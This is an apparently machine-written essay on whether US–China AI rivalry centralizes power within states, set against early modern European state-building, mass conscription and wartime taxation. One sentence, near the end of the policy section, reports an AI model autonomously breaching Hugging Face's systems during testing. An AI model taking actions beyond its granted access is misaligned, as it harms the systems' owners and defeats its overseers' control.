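# Interstate AI rivalry and the centralization of power at home

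## How rivalry abroad could centralize power at home

Interstate AI rivalry is lasting competition between states that treat each other's progress in artificial intelligence as a threat. The main rivals are the United States and China. Many historians and political scientists accept some form of the bellicist thesis, best known from the sociologist Charles Tilly, that preparing for and fighting wars drove rulers to build centralized states with taxes, armies and bureaucracies. If competition over AI has the same effect, a government that tries to stay ahead of a foreign rival may weaken its own checks and balances, the means by which legislatures, courts, lower levels of government, the press and private bodies can stop or correct an executive.

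Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a successful American project to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would endanger liberal democracy, because whoever controlled the system would have so much power. They are responding to the usual reason for racing China, which is that a Chinese victory would be a victory for authoritarianism. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States. Both arguments are conceptual and concern an extreme outcome. So far, most disputes over centralization have concerned the more ordinary questions of who may inspect a model before its release, who writes the rules for it and who can overrule them.

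### What there is to control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a model consists largely of weights, a long list of numbers that its developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Training and running the model take compute, the chips and data centers that do the calculations. The trained weights are a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model on their own chips without the developer's permission.

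A government can control AI through compute or through model weights, but the methods differ. Data centers are large and few firms make the best chips, so officials can count and subsidize both, and can stop chips at the border. Weights are easy to move, so protecting them means policing networks and staff. Controlling either one affects much of civilian life because AI is a general-purpose technology. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a missile.

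### From a dangerous rival to a stronger executive

The causal argument has four steps, any of which can fail. A rival appears dangerous, leaders conclude that they must pool the country's resources, pooling gives them new powers, and those powers remain after the danger has passed.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from an international system with no central authority, where help from others is uncertain and each state relies on its own strength. In such a system, a state has reason to be alarmed by a rival's gain even if the rival has done nothing hostile. Official statements about AI reflect this concern. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and the White House web page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance".

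The size of the danger is less clear. Horowitz wrote that if commercial firms do most of the inventing, military uses will spread quickly and being first will bring little advantage. If the important uses come out of defense research, or if only the richest states and companies can afford the computing, an early lead will matter much more. He was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, and did not settle which was more likely. But leaders act on their belief in the danger whether or not it is right, so the belief is enough to affect power at home.

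A dangerous rival does not necessarily require a country to centralize, and Americans who take China seriously differ a good deal over how much new power to give Washington. Wu (2025), in *Techno-Federalism*, describes a camp of realists in Washington who think that because China can mobilize data and industry from the center, the United States must copy parts of that strategy, including a bigger federal budget for military research. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner starts from the same premise but argues that America should compete in some other way, because a contest over who can centralize the most data, energy and capital suits Beijing. Sullivan (2022), President Biden's national security advisor, took a position between the two in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He praised the $52 billion that the CHIPS Act promised for semiconductors, and said the aim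 was to "crowd in" private capital rather than replace it.

Governments can gain new powers through statute, budget or presidential order, but also through routes that leave little trace in law. In *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power*, Davutoğlu observes that the United States has not nationalized any frontier AI firm, but that officials have come to treat the firms' models as part of the state's own capability through early access, testing, procurement and consultation with company executives. She adds that this work tends to run through the executive branch, with classified evaluations and less transparency. She lists kinds of cooperation without measuring them, but the mechanism is plausible because a legislature cannot easily check work it cannot see.

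In the last step, emergency measures become lasting changes in the state. The economic historian Robert Higgs described a ratchet effect, in which government powers grow in a crisis and only partly shrink back afterwards. The political scientist Harold Lasswell feared something worse, a garrison state in which specialists in violence dominate politics and the economy because the outside danger never ends. An AI race could resemble Lasswell's case more than Higgs's because of the goal the rival states are pursuing.

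### Why staying ahead has no end point

A government that wants enough capability for a fixed purpose, such as enough missiles to survive a first strike and retaliate, can stop building once it has them. If it wants to be ahead of a rival instead, the level it needs keeps changing with the rival's capability. Two rivals cannot both be ahead, so each side's success gives the other a reason for more effort.

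Sullivan's speech shows American policy moving from a mild version of this goal to a strong one. Export controls had followed what he called a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. This requires *a* to equal *b* plus a fixed margin, which a country can satisfy at least for a time. For advanced logic and memory chips, he replaced it with the goal of "as large of a lead as possible", which no value of *a* can satisfy, however high.

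He was speaking of chips and export controls, so extending his point to powers at home is an inference, though a fairly direct one. Leaders who justify a power by the need to stay ahead cannot name a date, or a level of capability, at which the need will end. A war usually ends with a surrender or a treaty, which gives a legislature an occasion to ask for its powers back. The purpose of the Super Intelligence Force, a coordinating body that President Trump announced on October 4, 2026, is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That purpose includes no such occasion. A race could still end if the rivals reached an agreement or if voters refused to pay for it.

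### Four directions of centralization

Power can move toward the center in four directions, and recent American AI policy offers an example of each.

- **From many AI developers to few.** *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts just five companies in control of the foundation models on which other products depend, and gives the need for compute as the cause.
- **From firms to the state.** In June 2026 Trump signed an order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that tells agencies to design a framework for early access. Developers could let the government into their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.
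- **From local to national government.** An earlier order, in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), tells the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds.
- **From legislature and courts to the executive.** Trump issued that earlier order before Congress had passed any national standard. Almost a year later, Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) traced the chief efforts to displace state rules to the White House and a federal agency; Congress had still passed no law on the matter.

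Some of these shifts are small. The early-access framework is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing, although the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified testing process to decide which models the framework covers. Attempts to shift power may also fail. Six months after Trump acted against state AI laws, states were passing more of them, as Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*. Colorado, however, replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against the old one. It is hard to say whether the suits caused the retreat, since governors elsewhere had already blocked broad AI bills as too onerous for the industry.

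A single policy can also shift power in some of the four directions and against others, and the order against state laws is the clearest case. Trump justified it by a "race with adversaries for supremacy" and argued that American firms must be free of cumbersome regulation to win. If it worked as written, AI firms would gain freedom from government, the states would lose power to Washington, and within Washington the president would have moved ahead of Congress. Saying only that the order "centralized" power would therefore obscure its effects. Wu's finding that the tech industry acts as a regulator alongside central and local government in both the United States and China helps explain why, since power that a state or province loses may go to a company.

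### Other causes of the same shift

Leaders may want to concentrate power over AI even without a rivalry, and use the rival as a pretext. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the tech industry, found that the loudest promoters of the "arms race" story were in the tech industry and the American defense establishment. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples, including Vice President Vance's warning about hostile foreign adversaries and Google's description of AI as a global competition that policy decisions will settle.

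People may believe a story that benefits them, so a better test of leaders' sincerity is how they act when taking the rival seriously would mean giving something up. In December 2025, the month of the order against state laws, the administration also agreed to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That decision is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of China drove every step. But officials can believe that such sales keep Chinese firms dependent on American hardware, so the decision doesn't prove bad faith. Even a pretext works only on an audience that fears the rival, so rivalry may speed up the centralization of power without being the motive for it.

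The AI industry may also become concentrated because of its own costs and economies of scale, even without a foreign rival. *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) finds that concentration rises as one moves upstream, from finished models back toward their inputs. These economic forces help explain why there are few developers, and they could also help explain why presidents override state laws. The paper draws on the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued in 2017 that a firm dominant in its market has both good reason to seek political influence and the resources to get it. Large firms that dislike fifty sets of state rules might well use that influence to ask for a single federal set.

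Fear of accidents and misuse could also lead the state to intervene. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warned that an overreaction to such dangers could help entrench a totalitarian regime. The law firm Crowell & Moring says the June 2026 order seems to respond to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. Concern about safety is hard to separate from rivalry in the order's text, which mentions new security risks, theft by adversaries and "global AI dominance" within a few lines.

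Over several months, alarm about AI models pushed the Trump administration toward state control, but rivalry with China held it back. Trump was due to sign a draft executive order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump said he did not want anything to "get in the way of that lead", as quoted in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026). He signed a scaled-back version on June 2. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had autonomously breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Trump then said he was weighing controls but again warned about losing ground to China, according to *Trump weighs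 tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

### Four questions for every case

Rivalry added little if a government was already centralizing power before its leaders saw a rival, or if states without rivals centralized power just as fast.

Testing the thesis that rivalry centralizes power requires identifying which kind of power moved and who gained it. The thesis predicts a shift toward the center, especially the executive. It fails if an announcement changed nothing, or if firms or provinces gained power instead. Arguments that use rivalry to oppose government control matter as much as arguments that use it to support control. Trump invoked the AI race when he acted against state laws and again when he declined to sign a federal review of new models. If both decisions counted as confirmation, the thesis would explain nothing, so his refusal to sign has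 to count against it.

*Did the shift last?* If the powers lapsed when the danger passed, that would show that a state can expand for an emergency and contract again. It is too early to know whether this will happen with AI, and the practical question is who could take the powers back. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Lau and colleagues report plans for wide oversight of AI companies and chip exports, and a redrafted bill that would leave stricter state AI laws in force. If Congress reversed the president's measures while the contest with China continued, that would be strong evidence against the claim that such powers last.

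Rulers who need money, soldiers or expertise often have to bargain for them, and may have to grant a parliament or a right to vote in return. If rivalry regularly forced such concessions, checks on the state could grow along with it, and power could centralize without creating the danger that critics fear. American governors of both parties have proposed that Washington oversee AI risks of national and international scope while states keep authority over how people use AI in fields the states already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Whether a group can demand concessions depends on what the ruler needs from it. For frontier AI, rulers need chips, data centers and engineers, most of which a handful of companies own or employ.

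## War and state-building in early modern Europe

In 1500 most European rulers lived largely on income from their own lands, hired mercenaries when they fought, and left much of the taxation to nobles, towns and local assemblies. By 1800 the strongest had standing armies, regular taxes and salaried officials. Charles Tilly attributed the change to war. His slogan, "War made the state, and the state made war", comes from his introduction to a 1975 collection of essays on the subject. He set out the mechanism in 1985 and expanded it into a book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States*, in 1990.

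Europe is the original case for the bellicist thesis. The European record is also long enough to include rulers who tried to centralize and failed, and some who gave up the attempt.

### How war led to taxes, and taxes to the state

Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, divided rulers' uses of organized force into four activities. War making removes or weakens rivals outside a ruler's territory, and state making does the same to rivals inside it. Protection is action against the enemies of the ruler's clients, such as the merchants or landlords who support him. Extraction supplies the means for the other three, by plunder, tribute or tax.

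Each activity made the others easier. In Tilly's idealized sequence, a lord fights well enough to dominate a large territory. To hold it he needs an army, and he has to get the men, food and money for it from the people who live there. Local lords already collect from those people and keep armed followers, so he can extract more only by destroying these rivals or buying them off. Collecting also creates institutions, including tax agencies, courts, police forces and treasuries, which help him raise more for the next war. Meanwhile he makes allies among particular classes, who lend him money or expertise in return for protection from their enemies.

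Local lords were the people most likely to lead a rebellion, but they were hard to get rid of because no king could fight without the troops they brought him. The Tudors broke up the English lords' private armies and demolished their fortresses, and in France Louis XIII and his minister Richelieu began destroying rebel castles in the 1620s. Rulers also won lords' cooperation by granting them tax exemptions, honorary offices and claims on the treasury.

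Tilly argues that the national state was an unplanned by-product of wars that rulers fought to hold off competitors and enjoy their power. If he is right, the lack of a plan to concentrate power over AI would be weak evidence that power won't be concentrated.

Charles Tilly's "War Making and State Making as Organized Crime" compares states to protection rackets. Tilly defines a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges to reduce it, whereas a legitimate protector shields people from a danger he does not control. By this definition, governments that invent or provoke foreign threats and then tax their subjects for defense are racketeers. An arms race is hard to classify this way because each government's buildup creates part of the danger that the other cites.

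War also left lasting debts and taxes. The French crown owed about 300 million francs in 1595 and about 3 billion, or roughly eighteen years of royal revenue, at Louis XIV's death in 1715. The English expected their kings to pay for peacetime government from royal property until Thomas Cromwell drafted bills in 1534 and 1540 that raised taxes for purposes other than war. Tilly saw a ratchet effect in both taxes and spending. But Parliament abolished Britain's wartime income tax in 1816, the year after Waterloo, and did without one until 1842, which shows that a legislature that controlled taxation could take back a major power for a generation.

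The 1990 book allowed for more differences between countries. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) summarizes it as arguing that rulers combined coercion and capital in different proportions. Prussia and Russia relied heavily on coercion, while France used a more even mix. The book also describes a shift from indirect rule through local elites to direct rule by the state's own officials, which most of Europe completed only after the French Revolution, if at all.

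### Prussia and England

War pushed both Prussia and England toward a stronger central government, but the two countries ended up with very different checks on it. The German historian Otto Hintze attributed much of the difference to geography. Prussia had land borders with stronger neighbors and needed a large standing army, which a king could also use against his own subjects. England was on an island and could rely more on its navy. The figures in *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) fit his account. In 1780 Prussia had 181,000 soldiers, up from 37,000 in 1700, and almost no navy. England's forces were about as large in total, but more than half the men served at sea.

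Prussia had few people and little commerce from which to pay for such an army. Tilly used it as his example of how high costs relative to resources produced an immense bureaucracy and militarized much of German society. After Prussia conquered the province of Silesia from Austria in 1740, it more than doubled the taxes collected there. Historians generally attribute the increase to the replacement of tax farmers (contractors who collected taxes for a profit) with salaried officials, and to the crown's suppression of the Silesian Estates, an assembly that had represented regional interests. These changes moved power from the province to the central government and from the assembly to the king.

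England's central government also grew stronger, but Parliament controlled the taxes that paid for war, especially after the revolution of 1688. The result was a heavily taxed country. Tax per head rose from about one and a half days' urban wages in 1500 to more than fifteen by the 1780s. *The Origins of State Capacity* (Besley and Persson 2009) cites estimates that taxes rose from 16 to 20 percent of GDP between 1715 and 1759, and that excises and other taxes on domestic goods and services came to supply more than three quarters of revenue. Estimates for the Napoleonic Wars range from 24 percent of national income in Tilly's essay to 36 percent of GDP in Besley and Persson.

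Tilly thought that England's commercial wealth let a fairly small fiscal apparatus raise these sums. John Brewer's *The Sinews of Power* describes a large, professional excise service, which makes it harder to explain English liberty by a shortage of officials. Who had to agree to the taxes seems to have mattered more. Tilly argued that bargains with taxpayers and lenders left rulers exposed to courts, assemblies and the withdrawal of credit, and that people won such concessions by resisting. Charles I, for example, lost a civil war after much of the gentry turned against him.

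The political scientist Brian Downing generalized this contrast. He argued that rulers who had to extract men and money for war from their own population tended to destroy the medieval assemblies that resisted them. The assemblies were more likely to survive where foreign money, geography or commercial wealth made this extraction unnecessary. Two countries are too few to prove such a rule, and Prussia and England differed in much besides their wars. But they show that power can shift from local to national government without also shifting from legislature to executive.

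### When war rewards a ruler for centralizing

Tilly's theory has trouble explaining why Europeans fought constantly in the Middle Ages without building strong states. Gennaioli and Voth add early China and precolonial Bali as places where frequent war did not produce strong states. China is a doubtful example, since scholars such as Victoria Hui trace the centralized Chinese state to those wars.

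Their explanation is that war rewards centralization only when winning depends on money. From the fifteenth century, cannon could bring down medieval walls in hours. Engineers responded with low, thick fortifications that were enormously expensive, and rulers began to keep drilled armies and permanent navies. Governments regularly spent 80 percent or more of their budgets on the military. Tilly had accepted that the cost of fortresses favored states with a bigger tax base, though he rejected the idea that artillery alone produced large states.

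Gennaioli and Voth's model has two rulers, each with a country made up of many districts. At first, a local power holder taxes each district and keeps the money. Because the power holders set their taxes separately, trade between districts is taxed twice, and little of it takes place. A ruler who takes over a district gains its revenue and revives its trade, but he has to crush or pay off the person who ran it. He begins with the weakest opponents, so each further district is harder to take over than the last. He must choose how many to take over without knowing whether there will be a war. If there is one, both rulers spend their current revenue on it, and the winner collects the later revenue of both countries.

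For two armies of equal size, the first ruler's chance of winning is

R₁ˢ / (R₁ˢ + R₂ˢ)

where R₁ and R₂ are the two rulers' revenues and s measures how much revenue matters. (Gennaioli and Voth write λ for s.) The table is an illustration with invented values of s, not an estimate from any war.

| Value of s | Chance of winning with equal revenue | With 10% more revenue | With twice the revenue |
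|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 51.2% | 58.6% |
| 2 | 50% | 54.8% | 80.0% |
| 4 | 50% | 59.4% | 94.1% |

For small changes around equality, the gain in percentage points is about s/4 times the percentage increase in revenue. A 10 percent increase therefore adds about 1.25 points when s is 0.5 and about 5 points when s is 2. These estimates are slightly higher than the exact figures in the table.

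Even an s of 2 would not be enough to make war favor centralization between two equal states. Suppose that war is certain. In peacetime, an extra unit of annual revenue would have been worth two units to the ruler, one now and one later. War uses up the first, and he has an even chance of losing the second to his enemy, so he loses 1.5 units on average. But the extra revenue also improves his chance of taking everything, which is worth s/2. This gain exceeds the loss only if s is above 3. Below that, the threat of war makes him centralize less than he would have in peace, because much of the extra revenue would go to pay for the war or to a conqueror.

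The threshold of 3 is only a rough guide. Gennaioli and Voth prove that the model has a stable solution only for s up to 1, a range in which war always discourages centralization. For higher values they use a simpler, linear version of the formula, in which the threshold depends on how much domestic opposition the ruler faces. As s rises, a united country reaches its threshold first. Its divided rival may then be better off giving up on centralization, particularly if its army is also less effective, because any revenue it raises will probably end up with the enemy. Poland roughly fits this description. Its noble assembly required unanimity and blocked reform. Its revenue was half of England's in 1500 but only about 5 percent of England's by 1780. Its neighbors eventually divided the whole country among themselves.

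In an extension of the model, a ruler can promise local power holders a share of the taxes, backed by an assembly or some other constraint on himself. He gives up part of the revenue but meets less resistance, so in a fairly united country a strong military threat leads him to build up both central government and the checks on it. This fits England well. It fits Prussia less well, because the crown there raised revenue by suppressing an assembly.

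### If compute took the place of revenue

In an AI race, s would measure how far a lead in compute turns into a decisive advantage over a rival state. If the rival can steal a model's weights, or reproduce the model cheaply a few months later, s is low. A government then gains little by pooling the country's compute, and a single national project might be a more attractive target for theft, much as a rich treasury attracted invaders. If the largest cluster yields a system that smaller clusters can't match, s is high and the case for pooling is much stronger. Horowitz describes two scenarios, one in which military AI spreads quickly through commerce, which implies a low s, and one in which it stays with the richest states, which implies a high s.

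People who argue that the race requires centralization are therefore assuming a high value of s. Gennaioli and Voth could look for evidence of this in hundreds of battles, but there is no such record for AI. The comparison is also loose because it is unclear what the winner of an AI race would take from the loser. Another difference is that early modern rulers had to build up their revenue district by district, whereas a few companies already hold much of the compute, so a government might obtain it by contract.

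The model's account of trade has a closer parallel in current policy. Rulers in the model can raise more money partly because a single authority replaces many uncoordinated local taxes, and the American order against state AI laws rests on a similar complaint about uncoordinated local rules. But in the model, centralizing taxes brings this benefit even without a foreign threat.

### Battles, taxes and borders

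Tilly wrote that his 1985 essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name". Economists and political scientists have since gone looking for some.

Besley and Persson calculated the share of years that present-day countries had spent in external wars between 1816 (or independence, if later) and 1975. They compared this share with measures of how well each state could tax and enforce contracts in recent decades. Countries with more war in their past collected more income tax relative to GDP, depended less on trade taxes (which even weak governments can collect at the border), and had more private lending. Only the legal protection of investors showed no clear link with war. A history of parliamentary democracy was also associated with higher capacity on several measures.

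They claim only a correlation. It weakens when they compare countries within the same region, so much of it comes from differences between regions such as Western Europe and Africa, which also differ in many other ways. The data also leave out states that war destroyed, and strong states may have fought more wars because they were already strong.

Gennaioli and Voth collected 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800, though their regressions use at most 257 of them. Before 1650 the richer side won less than half the time, and a larger revenue advantage did not help. After 1650 it won more often, and its chance of winning rose with the size of the revenue gap. Over the whole period, a one-standard-deviation increase in the gap raised the richer side's chance of winning from 54.5 to 62.8 percent. The evidence that money became more important is weaker than they suggest. Only 38 battles in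 the regressions date from before 1650, and the later effect, which they call highly significant, meets only the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance.

Gennaioli and Voth's tax data fit the idea that divided states dropped out. Among fragmented countries, taxes fell relative to wages from one half-century to the next in one case in eight before 1650 and one in three afterwards. Among cohesive countries, the share rose from zero to one in eight. These shares come from small numbers, since the main tax regressions have just 53 observations, 19 of them for fragmented countries. Gennaioli and Voth also used wars among a country's neighbors to predict its own, to rule out the possibility that rich governments simply chose to fight. The result supports them, but neighbors' wars predict a country's own rather poorly. Countries with tighter constraints on the executive raised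 more tax, as the English case would suggest.

Cederman and colleagues tested a different part of Tilly's theory, that war made states larger. They matched maps of European borders from 1490 to 1790 with a list of 346 interstate wars. The number of states fell from 263 to 215, much less than the decline Tilly described, from about two hundred in 1500 to as few as 25 in 1918. But a count gives a tiny principality the same weight as France. They therefore calculated the chance that two randomly chosen points in Europe belonged to the same state, which rose from 0.09 to 0.23.

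They then compared every possible pair of states and found that larger states gained far more land from smaller ones in wartime than in peace, and that states that had conquered land before tended to conquer more. Prussia and Russia grew mainly through war, but France gained slightly more land peacefully than through war, and the Habsburgs owed much of their early growth to marriage. The findings on decline are weaker, because for countries as a whole, past defeats did not clearly predict further losses.

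The consolidation eventually reversed. The same measure stayed above 0.3 throughout the nineteenth century, fell when the multiethnic empires collapsed after the First World War, and reached 0.17 after the breakup of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. Cederman and colleagues suggest nationalism and norms against conquest as causes of the decline, and warn against applying Tilly's theory unchanged to present-day states.

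All three tests concern the strength or size of states. None directly tests whether war moves power from a legislature to an executive, the change that matters most for checks and balances.

### Trade, Latin America and foreign loans

Broadstreet's *How War Made the State* is too generous in describing the bellicist theory as uncontested in Europe, since some critics doubt that war came first. Duck of Minerva's *Recentering the Catholic Church in European State Transformation* introduces the political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse's argument that medieval rulers copied many of their institutions from the Church. Others point to royal marriages and inheritance rules, which joined territories without conquest.

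Scott Abramson presented the most damaging quantitative evidence against the view that war favored large states. He mapped European states from 1100 to 1790 and found that the typical state became smaller over time and that large states were more likely to disappear. He argued that fertile land and growing towns supported many small states. Hendrik Spruyt had already emphasized the role of trade and noted that city-states and leagues of towns flourished alongside kingdoms. Spruyt also disputed the idea that states had to expand to survive, because many weak ones survived through alliances and bargaining.

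Cederman and colleagues used Abramson's maps in their reply. They argued that averages give too much weight to tiny states and that 1100 is too early a starting point for a theory about expensive warfare. They also found that small states were more likely to disappear in wartime, although large states disappeared more often in peacetime, for reasons such as dynastic union. This answers much of Abramson's case but less of Spruyt's, because a small state that finds a protector faces the same outside danger as Prussia and has less need to centralize.

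Latin America is the best-known failure of the theory outside Europe. In *Blood and Debt*, the sociologist Miguel Centeno argued that the new republics of the nineteenth century fought relatively few and limited wars, and paid for them with loans and customs duties. Their elites were divided and their administrations weak from the start, so the wars produced more debt and disorder than tax offices. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* lists the conditions that scholars have drawn from such cases, which make the theory easier to defend but much less general. Rivalry builds states where the government already has some capacity, where society is cohesive or has inclusive institutions, and where money can decide who wins. A dense population also helps, because it makes losing territory more damaging.

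Luis Schenoni's *Bringing War Back In* defends a stronger version of the theory that war builds states, arguing that the outcome of a war matters as well as the fighting. Winners tend to keep what they built for the war, while losers struggle to rebuild unless they face a new external threat. In early modern Europe many losing states disappeared, so looking only at the survivors makes war seem to build states reliably. In Latin America losers usually survived, so averaging winners and losers together hides the winners' gains.

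*Pawned States*, by the political scientist Didac Queralt, argues that nineteenth-century governments with easy access to cheap foreign loans could fight wars without setting up a tax administration. If they defaulted, they could renegotiate or hand particular revenues over to their creditors. Governments that had to fight when foreigners would not lend had to tax their own people, and they built more lasting capacity. A defender of Tilly can reply that borrowing at home worked differently, since English lenders and taxpayers had a voice in Parliament. Anyone who makes that reply accepts Queralt's main point, that war strengthens the state when the money has to be raised at home.

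Outside support can also remove the need for concessions. Tilly observed that many states founded after decolonization received their weapons and military training from abroad, without the long struggles that had forced European rulers to bargain with their subjects. Their armies could easily overshadow every other institution. A government that gets its AI systems from a foreign ally may similarly avoid having to raise the taxes or win the cooperation needed to build them, and could still use them on its own population.

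## Mass armies and the right to vote

Rulers in early modern Europe bargained mostly with subjects who had money. A landowner or merchant could refuse a tax or a loan, but if a farm laborer would not fight, the king could hire someone else. This changed once armies needed most of a country's young men. Between the 1790s and the 1940s, Western governments drafted ordinary men in unprecedented numbers, gave them and later women the vote, and began to tax the rich heavily. Several political scientists think governments extended the vote and taxed the rich in return for military service.

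If they are right, rivalry between states has sometimes strengthened both rulers and the checks on them. But the checks grew stronger because rulers needed people to fight and work, and a state whose army and economy ran on AI might need far fewer.

### Why governments had to offer something

In *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997), the political scientist Margaret Levi argued that a government can force some men into uniform, but that forcing millions is expensive because officials have to find everyone who hides or deserts. Most people comply willingly, she argued, if they trust the government and believe that others are doing their share. A draft that lets rich men pay for a substitute undermines this "contingent consent." Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, take this to imply that universal conscription is the best way to raise a very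 large army. Citizens could also refuse, as Australian voters did when they rejected compulsory service overseas in 1916 and 1917. Their government kept to volunteers.

*Forged Through Fire* (2016), by John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth, traces how rulers from ancient Athens to the present have granted rights in exchange for help in war. Rulers who needed money had to offer the rich secure property and a say over taxes, while those who needed large numbers of soldiers had to offer the poor a share of political power. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth argue that modern democracies protect both property and the vote because industrial war required both money and soldiers. They worry that drones, which reduce the need for soldiers, also give politicians less reason to listen to voters.

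### France from 1793 to 1812

In June 1793 the French revolutionaries adopted a constitution that gave almost all men the vote. In August, with foreign armies invading, they decreed the levée en masse, which made the whole population liable to serve. Together these looked like an exchange of votes for service, but according to Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, the constitution never went into effect and France held no elections under it. The constitution that replaced it in 1795 explicitly tied the vote to service, giving it to men who had fought in at least one campaign as well as to those who paid a direct tax, although domestic servants still could not vote.

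The exchange did not last. Napoleon reduced elections to a formality and let wealthy men escape the draft by paying for a replacement. His armies were still slightly larger than those of the revolution, with 800,000 men in 1812.

The levée en masse was also a smaller military break than its reputation suggests. Onorato and colleagues put the French army at 732,474 men in 1794, about twice its size in 1747. Because the population had grown, the share of French people under arms rose by only 60 percent, to 2.7 percent, and it fell back to between 1.4 and 1.7 percent over the next three years. The share passed 15 percent in the First World War.

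### How railways made mass armies possible

Before railways, a large army could not carry enough food, so it lived off the surrounding land and had to keep moving or starve once it had eaten everything nearby. No government could have kept millions of soldiers in the field, however willing the population was. Trains removed this limit by bringing food, ammunition and more men, while the telegraph let generals command so many soldiers.

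Onorato and colleagues tested this explanation on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They used 443 observations, each covering one country in one year of war, and looked for jumps at three dates. The first was 1789, the start of the French Revolution, when many scholars think nationalism made mass armies possible. The second was 1859, when France first moved troops by rail on a significant scale, and the third was 1970, when effective cruise missiles were becoming available. Their method compares each country with itself over time, so fixed differences between countries, such as geography, don't affect the results.

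| Break | Average change in army size | Change in share of population under arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1789 | −24,000 (not significant) | +0.3 points (not significant) |
| 1859 | +2.03 million | +2.1 points |
| 1970 | −1.17 million | −2.0 points |

The jump in 1859 could have causes other than railways, so the researchers also measured railways directly. Each additional thousand kilometers of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime, or 32,000 to 35,000 after adjusting for population, income, literacy and democracy. After accounting for track, the 1859 jump was no longer significant for army size, though part of it remained for the share of the population under arms. States planning large armies might have built more railways for that purpose, but earlier research found that governments expecting war tended to nationalize their railways without laying more track. Another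 check is to compare Britain's army with its navy, which did not rely on trains at sea. Between 1813 and 1917, the navy grew by about 150 percent, while the army grew by more than 1,200 percent.

The evidence that later weapons ended the mass army is weaker. Few great-power wars have taken place since 1970, and the countries that acquired cruise missiles were also acquiring nuclear weapons and much else. The link between missiles and smaller armies disappears if both world wars are left out.

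Universal conscription, meaning a draft with no exemption for property owners and no paid substitutes, mostly came after the railway. Prussia introduced it in 1813, though many better-off men still avoided service. Austria followed in 1868, Japan in 1873, Russia in 1874, France (permanently) in 1905, Britain in 1916 and the United States in 1917. States with more railway track were more likely to have universal conscription, but not more likely to have conscription in general, which many states had used long before. This supports Levi's idea that governments had to spread the burden more fairly once they wanted very large armies. It also means the conditions for the bargain lasted only about a century.

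### Taxing the rich to match the draft

The best evidence that mass armies won concessions comes from taxes. David Lloyd George, then Britain's finance minister, argued in 1914 that while millions were volunteering to risk their lives, men who could not volunteer would not begrudge giving up a fair share of their possessions. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage 2015) cites his speech as an example of a "compensatory argument". If the state has already demanded more from everyone else than from the rich, a tax on the rich can seem fair even to people who otherwise dislike such taxes.

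Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage tested this in a 2010 article on income tax, comparing countries that fought the First World War with mass armies to countries that did not. Their threshold for mass mobilization was 2 percent of the population in the military, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *The Conscription of Wealth*. The average top rate of income tax in mobilized countries rose from 4 percent in 1913 to 63 percent in 1920, while in the other countries it rose from 10 to 17 percent, according to figures from their later book reported in New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation*. In the United States, the top rate went from 7 to 77 percent, according to the 2010 article as quoted by Michigan Radio. The gap between mobilized and other countries was smaller in the Second World War.

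A second study, *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2012), covered taxes on inherited wealth in 19 countries over two centuries. It again compared changes in countries that mobilized with changes in those that did not. It found very strong evidence that mass mobilization affected these taxes and little evidence that wider suffrage did, which counts against the assumption that poor voters tax the rich as soon as they can.

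High wartime taxes probably reflect ideas of fairness as well as the cost of fighting. According to the Russell Sage Foundation account, the lowest tax rates hardly moved during the First World War while the highest often quadrupled. A government interested only in revenue would probably have raised both. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, add that the rich resist because they expect the war to cost them wealth. In their data on up to 18 countries, mass war led to heavier taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent them.

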